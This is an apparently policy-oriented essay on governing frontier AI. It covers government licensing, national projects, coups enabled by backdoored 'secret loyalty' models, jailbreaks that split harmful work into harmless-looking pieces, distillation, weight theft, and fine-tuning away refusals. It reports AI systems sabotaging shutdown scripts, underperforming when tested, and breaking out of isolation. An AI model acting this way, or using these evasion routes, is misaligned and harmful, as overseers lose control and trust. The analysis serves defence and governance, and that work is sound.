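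OpenAI seems to have learned the lesson quickly. On June 26 it launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it got approval for a wide release in July. Adam Conner describes the sequence in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and argues that these steps together amount to licensing, whatever the wording of the June order. A company that has watched a competitor lose its best product overnight will treat a government request as an instruction. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, that the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether companies might share them with foreign governments.

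The danger Conner describes doesn't depend on who is president, though his think tank, the Center for American Progress, is left-leaning and critical of this administration. He imagines an administration secretly deciding that one political party's national committee is a "trusted partner" that may have the newest model before an election, while denying it to the other party's. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because the government's decision was arbitrary and came after the model's release.

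The legal basis is uncertain too. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats export law as a strained fit for the Commerce Department's action. Before the shutdown, the June order had prompted a confident prediction in Just Security that courts would immediately thwart any permit system without a plausible statutory basis. But a company that needs its product back by next week may prefer making a deal to waiting for a judge.

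Nearly all of these critics want the government to have some power. Anthropic says the state should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions that courts can review. Congress has not yet passed such a law. The White House has continued to act on its own, with September's voluntary accord and a task force in October called the Super Intelligence Force. The Washington Examiner reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead the task force.

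### A single national project

Some people want the government to run the development of superintelligence as well as supervise it. Their usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year working out how such a project could succeed and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and constitutional lawyers.

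Harris and Harris base their case for a public project mostly on spying. They believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. One researcher told them of a running joke that the researcher's own employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, so Beijing might learn of a breakthrough at OpenAI before Washington does. In that situation, they argue, the United States has no lead to lose. A properly secure data centre takes years to build, and a company racing its competitors has little reason to pay for one. They also think private laboratories are neglecting the problem of control, and that a public project could take it into account when deciding what to build. They admit that a superintelligence may turn out to be uncontrollable.

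If the laboratories' security is this weak, the argument for improving it is very strong, but it is less clear that the government has to own the project. It could instead set security standards for private data centres, pay for the expensive measures and send inspectors, much as it does with private companies that make weapons.

Harris and Harris recognise that a national project would concentrate power, and they want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group could use the technology unchecked. This is an odd model to choose, because in the United States the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Officers check that the order is genuine, but nobody has to agree that it is wise. The arrangement is good at preventing anyone else from using the weapons, but it does little to restrain the president.

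A single project would also remove people who can now object. Anthropic could fight the Pentagon in court because it was a separate organisation with its own money and lawyers. The head of a government laboratory who objected could be dismissed. Competing companies can also find problems by testing one another's systems, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a regulatory choke point created with good intentions will "inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. It was discussing government approval before release, which would give the government much less control over the technology than running the only project.

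Foreign governments would have their own objections. Harris and Harris want their project to include operations that disrupt similar projects abroad. Sarvia could hardly regard those operations as defensive.

### How a small group could seize power

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs the help of many people. Soldiers have to surround the parliament, officials have to process the orders and technicians have to keep the telephones working, and any of them can refuse. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, soldiers sent to the National Assembly were slow to act against the legislators inside. The legislators voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours.

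*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. A head of government who could replace soldiers and officials with obedient machines would no longer need to persuade them. This could happen openly, because each replacement might save money or lives, and few people would object to a faster tax office or a robot that clears mines. After enough of these changes, the leader would depend on hardly anyone who could refuse to cooperate.

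The report also describes secret loyalty, in which a system appears to serve its owner but serves someone else. Suppose a senior engineer at Dunmore trains the company's model to favour the chief executive whenever the two of them send a certain signal. The model behaves perfectly in tests because they never include the signal. The army buys it to run its drones, the police buy it to run their communications, and Dunmore uses it to help train the next version, which inherits the loyalty. When the signal is sent, the chief executive gains control of the armed forces without any general having joined the plot.

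A few officials or executives might also have exclusive access for months to an AI that is superhuman at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them. They could do some of this legally, for example by using it to win elections or ruin competitors. A national project and a company with a long lead would both create such a group.

Michael's memorandum against Anthropic raised a fear close to secret loyalty, that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". An army could reasonably worry about this with any model. The California court found no explanation in the record of how Anthropic could have planted them, or why the Pentagon's own tests before each deployment would miss them. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and said instead that it didn't trust the company. A government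 needs a way to check for hidden loyalties, partly to catch real ones and partly to stop an official from ruining a company by alleging one.

The Forethought report proposes that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders audit the models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with more than one group. It also proposes that governments set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a single corrupted model could not control the whole army.

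Auditing can work, at least on a small scale. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but could not examine its weights or training data, failed. Any outside auditor would therefore need deep access to a company's most valuable secrets. The hidden aim was also fairly harmless, and the experiment did not involve a superintelligence helping to conceal it.

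Training models to refuse illegal orders would restore something like the check that reluctant soldiers provide, but it might be hard to persuade an army to accept such models. The appeals court in Washington counted the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude as support for the Pentagon's decision. The Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses, so in principle it could accept a model that refuses unlawful ones. But somebody has to decide during an emergency whether an order is lawful, and officials may not want to leave that decision to a machine trained by a supplier they distrust.

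The other protections also have drawbacks. Sharing a powerful system with more groups gives spies more places to steal it from. Using several suppliers requires several systems of roughly equal ability, which means a close race between developers. And the executives who write a company's rules, or the ministers who write a government's, may be the people those rules are meant to stop.

### The Chinese party-state

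In China, a company is much less likely to hold political control of the system. The state's authority over developers goes well beyond its safety and content rules for AI. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Companies with enough Communist Party members must accommodate a party branch. In 2021, a state-backed investor took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and a seat on the subsidiary's board.

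In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant Group, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Ten days later, and two days before trading was due to start, they stopped Ant's stock-market listing, which would have been the largest in history. Ma later gave up control of the company. It is hard to imagine Ant suing the regulators and winning, or DeepSeek refusing a military contract and taking the defence ministry to court.

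The difference between the two countries was less striking in June. The US government got two models taken offline in an evening, through a process that outsiders could not see, and the Chinese government could hardly have done it faster. But Anthropic was able to publish its disagreement the same day, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter supporting its account. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic also won a judgment against the president's order. These checks are slow and incomplete, but China has no real equivalent.

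Beijing's power over its companies has limits too. Officials can order a developer to build something, but they can't give its engineers the ability to build it, and they may not understand the result. The party also depends on millions of soldiers, police officers and censors to carry out its wishes. If AI replaced them, whoever directed the AI would depend less on the rest of the party. China's leaders therefore have their own reason to worry about secret loyalty, since a model that secretly favoured one faction would threaten the others.

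### When a lawful order looks catastrophic

The worrying cases so far have involved somebody abusing power, but a case in which everybody acts properly is harder. Suppose Sarvia is moving its missiles, and Dunmore's elected government, with parliament's approval, lawfully orders the company to have its superintelligence disable Sarvia's nuclear command network. Dunmore's engineers think there is a one in ten chance that the attack will only partly work and that Sarvia will launch whatever it still controls.

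If Dunmore can refuse and cannot be overruled, a few unelected managers have a veto over national defence. If it can't, the people who best understand how the system might fail have no way to prevent a nuclear war. Most people would dislike both arrangements.

In February, Amodei tried to separate questions about what the technology can do from questions about military policy. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that some uses were beyond what present AI could do safely and reliably. Dunmore could say the same. Its engineers know more than any minister about how the attack might fail, but they have no special authority on whether to risk a war. But the order raises both kinds of question. The one-in-ten figure is an engineering estimate, while whether it is too high is a political judgment, and the ministers may think that waiting for Sarvia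 to fire first is riskier.

Dunmore's managers could resign, warn parliament, or refuse in public and accept the penalty. The government could respond to any of these. But the managers shouldn't secretly train the system to fail when it receives such an order. That would be a secret loyalty, even if the motive were good, and a government that discovered one would have little reason to believe any developer again.

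A better arrangement might require a second body to agree before the system acts. Independent evaluators could examine the engineers' estimate, and a court or a small parliamentary committee could decide whether the order should stand. They would have to work quickly, because a missile crisis may last a few days. In Anthropic's dispute, the first final judgment came six months after the president's order, and the appeal was still unsettled in late November. The evaluators and the committee would therefore need to be in place, with the necessary clearances, long before a crisis.

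Even that would work only while the government needed Dunmore's help. When the Pentagon dispute began, Anthropic had already delivered its models and could not switch them off. If Dunmore's government had the weights, and engineers who could train the refusals out of them, it could carry out the attack without asking the company.

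## What happens to safeguards when a hostile state uses or copies the model

Sarvia might train out the refusals too if it had the weights. But it may only have an account with Dunmore under a false name, or a weaker model that it trained on answers from Dunmore's model. How far Dunmore's control extends into Sarvia depends on which safeguards carry over in each case.

A developer like Dunmore has roughly four layers of protection: account and location checks, filters and monitoring on its own servers, refusals trained into the weights, and the power to withdraw the service.

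| Layer | Sarvia rents access | Sarvia distils the model | Sarvia downloads open weights | Sarvia steals closed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and location checks | Apply, unless a false identity defeats them | Apply while Sarvia collects answers, but not to its copy | Gone | Gone |
| Filters and monitoring | Apply | Apply while Sarvia collects answers, but not to its copy | Gone | Gone |
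| Trained refusals | Apply | May pass to the copy in part, by accident | Present until somebody retrains the model | Present until somebody retrains the model |
| Power to withdraw service | Applies | Can stop further copying, but can't recall the copy | Gone | Gone |

The last two columns are identical. As far as safeguards go, a thief gets what the developer of an open-weight model gives away.

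### Spies with customer accounts

Renting looks like the best case for Dunmore because all four layers apply. In the rules-for-users route, though, Sarvian ministries signed up openly, which real hostile states mostly can't do. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so anyone using it on behalf of those governments has already got past the first layer. Checking identities is hard even for a company that wants to do it, as Anthropic found when the US government ordered it to cut off foreigners in June 2026.

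In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operation had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, sometimes in only a few minutes.

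The group got past the model's refusals by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and by dividing the attack into small technical jobs that each looked harmless. The activity was so persistent that it eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. The bans stopped those accounts from using Claude but could not recover the stolen data, and Anthropic found signs that the operators had passed their access to the victims' networks on to other teams. Claude had also been rather unreliable. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. A better model would presumably make fewer of these mistakes.

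Later cases show the same mixture of success and failure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group whose methods match Russian state espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to build software for choosing which enemy radars and missile sites to suppress, then changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

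A weapons team in northern Yemen used Claude instead of human engineers to write guidance software. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the team's requests, but not all. The team test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic closed the accounts, but by then the team had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

Any filter will struggle to detect a harmful project that is split into small requests. It can easily refuse a request for missile guidance software, but someone who asks for help cleaning up noisy sensor readings may be building a missile, a toy drone or a fitness tracker. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian operator, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards were less consistent when the same operator broke the work into pieces. To catch this, a developer has to know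 who the customer is and connect requests made over weeks, perhaps from several accounts.

A ban can also keep a user out only briefly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a service that gave virologists, some of them linked to military institutions, access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't sell it. The operator was back within days. When Claude would refuse a request, the service sent it to another company's more permissive model, so refusals did little to hinder its customers.

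Still, the safeguards limited what some users obtained. A researcher working on dangerous forms of bird flu could use only Anthropic's weakest models, because filters on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic judged that the weakest models gave mainly clerical help. The company is assessing its own product and can count only the misuse it found, but it has also published failures, such as the operator who returned within days.

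A superintelligence would make this contest easier for Dunmore in some ways and harder in others. Dunmore could use its system to recognise when thousands of innocent-looking requests add up to a weapon. If Dunmore were far ahead, a customer it refused would also have no comparable system to turn to. But a ban only stops future requests, so closing an account the next morning would achieve little if the system could design a new weapon in an afternoon.

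### Copying a model through its answers

Some customers may query a model mainly to train their own model on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude. The company counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

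Distillation is an ordinary way to make a smaller, cheaper model, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic objects to secrecy, false accounts and broken terms of service. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for Fortune, placed the accusation in a long-running global debate over the line between fraud and industry practice. China's Commerce Ministry sided with industry practice in September, when it rejected similar charges from American security agencies.

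In February, Anthropic responded with software to detect the copying, stronger checks on some types of account, and more sharing of information with other developers. The copying continued at a much larger scale. By September, Anthropic had identified campaigns by seven Chinese developers, and its counts for five of them add up to about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba alone accounted for more than 151 million between May and July. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but it's hard to see the February measures as a success.

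A copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards because the copier chooses which of the model's answers to train on. A developer that wants its own model to program better collects successful answers about programming and has no use for refusals, so those answers won't teach the copy when to refuse. The original model's account checks and filters are separate software, so they don't appear in the answers.

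General reasoning also carries over between subjects. Anthropic reports that a model distilled from a leading one can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either. In February it called such copies "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards, and in September it said the safeguards do not transfer. The September claim is probably a little too strong, because a copier who also collects refusals might reproduce some of them. Anthropic also competes with these companies and wants tighter export controls on their chips, so independent safety tests of the Chinese models are better evidence of what they will refuse.

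Whoever copies a model can also add their own limits. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from those topics. If Sarvia distilled Dunmore's system, it could easily end up with a model that refuses to discuss the last election but would help design a nerve agent.

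Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek, while copying Claude, had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to it and passed off its answers as their own models' work. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person. Another exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. These customers thought they were using a Chinese model, but their requests went to an American one that could refuse them, and Anthropic could see what they sent. For a short time, Anthropic's rules extended into two hostile states because two Chinese companies had deceived their customers, though no government that learned of this would want it to continue.

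Anthropic has since made copying harder. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full version, and the owners of suspicious accounts may have to prove their identity. The company also tries to trace false accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, stopped trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills after the safeguards spoiled its results. It switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its staff thought these had weaker protection. One developer's safeguards therefore do little to protect an ability if a less careful company sells something similar.

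The surest protection against distillation is to sell the model to hardly anyone. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. Dunmore could keep its superintelligence entirely for internal work. Sarvia would then have nothing to distil, but it would also have no account for Dunmore to supervise.

### How well developers protect the weights

A model that nobody can rent is still worth stealing. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

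- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop most professionals who are looking for an easy target.
- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.
- Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies, which can carry out more than 100 of them a year.
- Level 5 should stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

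A state that believed superintelligence would decide who dominated the world would make stealing it a top priority, so Dunmore would need level 5 security. RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching level 5 was "currently not possible". The experts it consulted disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the level 3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously delay the best state agencies.

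Developers don't seem to have reached level 5 since. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from leading AI companies, wants the companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. An older talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most laboratories at level 2 or 3. They may well have improved since then, and companies have good reasons not to disclose their exact weaknesses, but the task force would be unlikely to set this target if the companies working with it had already met it.

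Dunmore could easily have a system worth stealing before it has a safe place to keep it. The draft is meant mainly for a company that is close to automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and Amodei's view that AI might be only a year or two from building its successor by itself. Secure data centres and new security features for chips take years to prepare.

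Thiergart and colleagues propose disconnecting the computers that hold the most sensitive models from the internet and physically limiting how fast data can leave them. If the weights fill two terabytes, for example, and the only connection out carries one megabyte per second, a thief who defeated every other defence would still need 23 days to copy them. At a tenth of that speed, copying would take more than seven months, and someone would probably notice the theft.

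These measures would slow ordinary work. Each protected group of machines would have to be in one building, and the draft concedes that training a model across several sites might become impossible. It also concedes that companies may be unable to vet their own staff well enough without government help.

They are also hard to combine with selling access. The draft's isolated network is for developing, training and using models inside the company. A model that serves customers has to be reachable from outside, and RAND did not think existing products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state. So the more Dunmore relies on supervising Sarvia as a customer, the harder it is to stop Sarvia from stealing the model.

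Companies also have little commercial reason to pay for these protections. If Sarvia uses a stolen model to attack a third country, most of the harm falls on people who aren't Dunmore's customers. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry and government to rank possible improvements. Those surveyed rated a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important. The paper also calls for public funding for protections that no single company can justify commercially. It discloses that some of its contributors work for firms that sell AI security and might profit from its advice, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on trusting them.

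Protecting the weights would not protect the ideas behind them. A later RAND report on research insights finds that these are harder to secure than weights because they are spread among many people and documents. An engineer can't memorise terabytes of numbers but may remember a better way to train a model. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, mentions an engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design from Google. If Sarvia used stolen ideas to build its own system, that system would lack Dunmore's safeguards from the start.

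The security level also affects how many hostile states the third premise has to cover, since a state that can steal a superintelligence counts. There might be very few such states if Dunmore could stop any attack short of a top-priority operation by a leading power, but there would be more at level 3. North Korea could not plausibly train such a system today, but RAND cites an estimate that it spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations.

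### How long refusals survive retraining

Once Sarvia has stolen or downloaded the weights, the second route depends entirely on the refusals trained into them. Researchers can measure how durable those refusals are by training a model further and checking what it still refuses.

Ordinary refusals are fragile. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training on just ten examples, costing less than 20 cents, could undo the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even further training on harmless examples weakened the refusals somewhat, so a company that adapts a model to answer questions about its products may unintentionally remove some of the protection.

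Researchers then tried to build refusals that last. TAR, a method published by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues in 2024, was designed to withstand hundreds of steps of hostile retraining, each a small adjustment of the weights. Later that year, Qi and other colleagues tested TAR and a similar method and found that small changes to the test could make the protection fail. They warned that such defences can easily look more durable than they are. An attacker can keep trying different kinds of retraining until one works.

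*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, kept dangerous knowledge out of models from the start by removing material relevant to biological weapons from the training data. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. Filtering the data was more than ten times as durable as the earlier methods the study compared, and the models did no worse on unrelated tasks.

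That is real progress against an amateur, but 300 million tokens is about as much text as 2,000 long books, and a state weapons institute could probably supply more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information included in a request. And the approach seems unlikely to work for a superintelligence, which could presumably figure out much of what its developers had left out, just as human scientists originally did.

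Durable refusals may still be possible, but these experiments used modest budgets, and a state would have far more time, money and computing power. Hardware that blocks altered weights from running might last longer as a safeguard, but only if Sarvia had to use that hardware. For now, Dunmore should expect its model to obey the commander of any Sarvian military base that has the weights.

### What a thief would still lack

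Some people think stealing a model matters less than it seems, because the thief would still need chips to run it, staff who understand it and regular updates. "Lock Down the Labs", an essay in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, argues instead that an adversary could match a developer's "trillions of dollars" and decades of work just by stealing one file.

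A state that steals a model still needs chips to run it. Running a model is much cheaper than training it, but the total cost depends on how much the thief uses it. RAND cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4 and put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, 1% of the training budget would have paid for more than 100 billion words of output. A superintelligence might cost far more to run, but the thief would still avoid the cost of training.

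Suppose Dunmore has enough chips to run a million copies of its system and Sarvia can run 20,000. Dunmore then has 50 times as much labour for research, so Sarvia will struggle to keep up. Sarvia has not matched Dunmore, as Aschenbrenner's argument would suggest. But the shortage of chips protects Sarvia's neighbours much less than it protects Dunmore's lead, because 20,000 superhuman engineers could do a great deal of harm, and designing one terrible weapon might take only a few of them.

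The point about staff is weaker. Engineers who didn't build a model will take longer to get it running and may run it badly. But the weapons team in Yemen used Claude because it could replace engineers, and a superintelligence could presumably explain how to install it, so a thief would need less outside expertise for a more capable model.

A stolen copy doesn't receive Dunmore's updates, so it falls behind as Dunmore's own version improves. If AI is speeding up research, the copy might be hopelessly outclassed by Dunmore's latest system within months. But it would still be just as dangerous to a hospital or a small country that didn't have Dunmore's latest defences. Sarvia could also use the copy to design a better one, although a shortage of chips would slow this down, or it could steal the updates too. According to RAND, most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before being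 discovered.

Sarvia would also lack some safeguards it might want. Many of the measures that stop a system acting against its operators are outside the weights. For example, the monitors that could have caught OpenAI's agents a day before they breached Hugging Face were separate software. Sarvia's engineers would have to build their own monitors for a system they hadn't designed, and they would probably remove its refusals before changing anything else in it.

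That change could have side effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and even said that AI should enslave people, although nobody had trained it to do so. While removing Dunmore's limits, Sarvia might unintentionally damage the system's obedience to Sarvia as well.

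## Whether rival states would control the systems they build themselves

If Sarvia trains its own superintelligence, the system will have none of Dunmore's safeguards, so any limits on it will have to come from Sarvia. Those limits depend on whether Sarvia's rulers want to control the system, whether its engineers know how, and whether anyone in the country can make a laboratory stop when something looks wrong.

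Sarvia's rulers would want a machine that obeys them, even if they order it to attack a neighbour. So they could sincerely want to prevent loss of control and still build a system that neighbouring states would dread.

Most of the evidence about real rivals concerns China, the rival closest to the American developers in capability. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year, but only by months.

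### Framework 3.0

On September 14, 2026, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, the third version of its guidance on AI risk. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, directed the work.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the worry about losing control back to the 2024 framework, which said nobody could rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 framework added that AI might first make a sudden "leap" in intelligence.

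By 2026 TC260 was describing incidents that had already happened, in which models changed or disabled the script meant to shut them down, did worse on purpose when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of isolation and into real systems to improve their scores. It doesn't name the models. The break-in sounds very much like the one by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. The shutdown case resembles a 2025 experiment by the American group Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. If TC260 had those cases in mind, it has learned about loss of control partly from American failures.

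The preface also warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people may be unable to foresee or control how fast it improves or in what direction.

TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. A more practical appendix on agents, as described in OhmyNews' Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's chilling AI risk warning"), recommends giving each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible. A person should approve high-risk actions, and the operator should cancel a retired agent's credentials and stop any processes it has left running. This is sensible advice for agents that do routine work such as handling invoices, but a person asked to approve a superintelligence's actions might not understand them.

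The framework also has priorities that an American safety researcher wouldn't expect. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the first priority, and it lists foreign export controls, which can cut off the supply of chips and software, among AI's inherent safety risks. On this view, the restrictions that Amodei wants in order to protect the American lead are a safety risk.

### What a Chinese developer has to obey

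The framework is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview that regulators can still use it to judge companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* ["AI safety governance, upgraded again!"], 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the previous version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

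In May 2026 three Chinese agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents, and said users should keep the final decision. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

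China's main binding rules for chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that these rules apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. The company may have to pass a security assessment and register before launch, and regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. But no independent evaluator has a right to stay inside the laboratory during training, and publishing a model's weights may not count as offering a service.

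Like the American order of June 2026, these rules may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research, and a superintelligence could easily begin as such a model.

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, China's official guidelines for AI emergency response also mention the risks of the most advanced models only briefly, and a new AI clause in the country's Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the internet regulator, said in September that China urgently needed more routine professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and weak safeguards. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What Framework 3.0 focuses on") quotes his remarks alongside much more optimistic ones by other officials.

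Chinese officials need less written authority than American ones, though. Regulators stopped Ant Group's listing two days before trading was due to start, so they could probably stop a training run without a new law. But they would have to know that the run was dangerous, and they would need the missing tests to find out.

### An "intelligence explosion" in the party's journal

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an article on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that self-improving AI systems could advance faster and faster. The article warned that such AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential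 risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

Readers disagree about whether the article signals a change of policy. It may express only the journal's view, and it doesn't call for anyone to slow down. The Chinese term can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", and some readers take it that way. The article appeared three days before Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen, so foreign governments may have been part of its intended audience.

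The article probably matters most because it lets Chinese academics and officials discuss human extinction without seeming to repeat Anthropic's concerns, though such discussion is still far from a policy. In an earlier report, described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people might lose control of very advanced AI but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. Chinese developers also discuss self-improving AI without apparent concern. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

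A rule restricting those plans would be better evidence of a change in policy. A July commentary, 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts building itself"), suggests what such a rule might contain. It sorts AI research into five levels by how much of the work AI does. Ordinary help with coding would need no extra limits, while a system that carries out most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits. Fully self-improving AI would be banned in principle unless people supervised it, and every experiment would need the highest level of security and a joint international evaluation. The commentary also recommends using different systems to propose, carry out and judge each change, so that no AI can approve its own improvements. No Chinese regulator has adopted this, but the idea is being discussed in the Chinese business press as well as in California.

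### What Beijing seems to fear

*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese leaders worry more about political and social disorder than about runaway machines. They don't want AI to produce fake videos of leaders, say the wrong thing about Tiananmen Square or help start a mass movement that could topple the party. Chinese companies have less computing power than their American rivals, so they think AI self-improvement is still far from taking off, and policymakers seem to agree.

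China's rules largely support this reading, since most of them concern the content AI produces for the public. They have given regulators useful practice in testing models before release, but a model that avoids every forbidden topic can still disable its own shutdown script.

Chan also sees signs of change, and the evidence so far supports this. State media covered the Hugging Face attack widely. Xi spoke in July about loss of control, and a senior cybersecurity official later warned of "extreme loss of control". If Beijing's calm depends on the belief that takeoff is distant, a few more incidents could end it fairly quickly. jacquesthibs, writing on LessWrong, has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AI that matches people but don't yet expect AI that far exceeds them. If that is right, they are unlikely to be preparing very hard to control such a system.

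A different explanation is that Beijing trusts its own power. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), Lily Kuo suggests that officials might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, imposing an internet blackout and arresting those responsible. The government has already imposed a blackout on a scale that is hard to imagine in the United States. After deadly riots in 2009, it cut off internet access for about ten months in most of Xinjiang, a region of more than 20 million people.

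Such power would be a real advantage against a system confined to a few Chinese data centres, but it would help much less once copies were running abroad. The party is also making AI riskier to switch off by using it for internal security. RAND's *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* describes AI platforms that look for corruption, monitor "sensitive" people and flag possible unrest. These platforms create single points of failure, and local officials have strong incentives to manipulate the data. If the police needed an AI to find the party's enemies, the party would see danger in switching it off as well as in leaving it running.

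Shutting down a dangerous AI system also depends on somebody reporting the problem. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, which turned out to be Covid. On a podcast by the consultancy Trivium, *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer says Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. The podcast also cites Covid to suggest that after a major AI incident, Beijing would not share what had happened. Beijing might still contain the incident at home, but its silence could be disastrous for a foreign hospital whose computers the same system had reached.

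### The money

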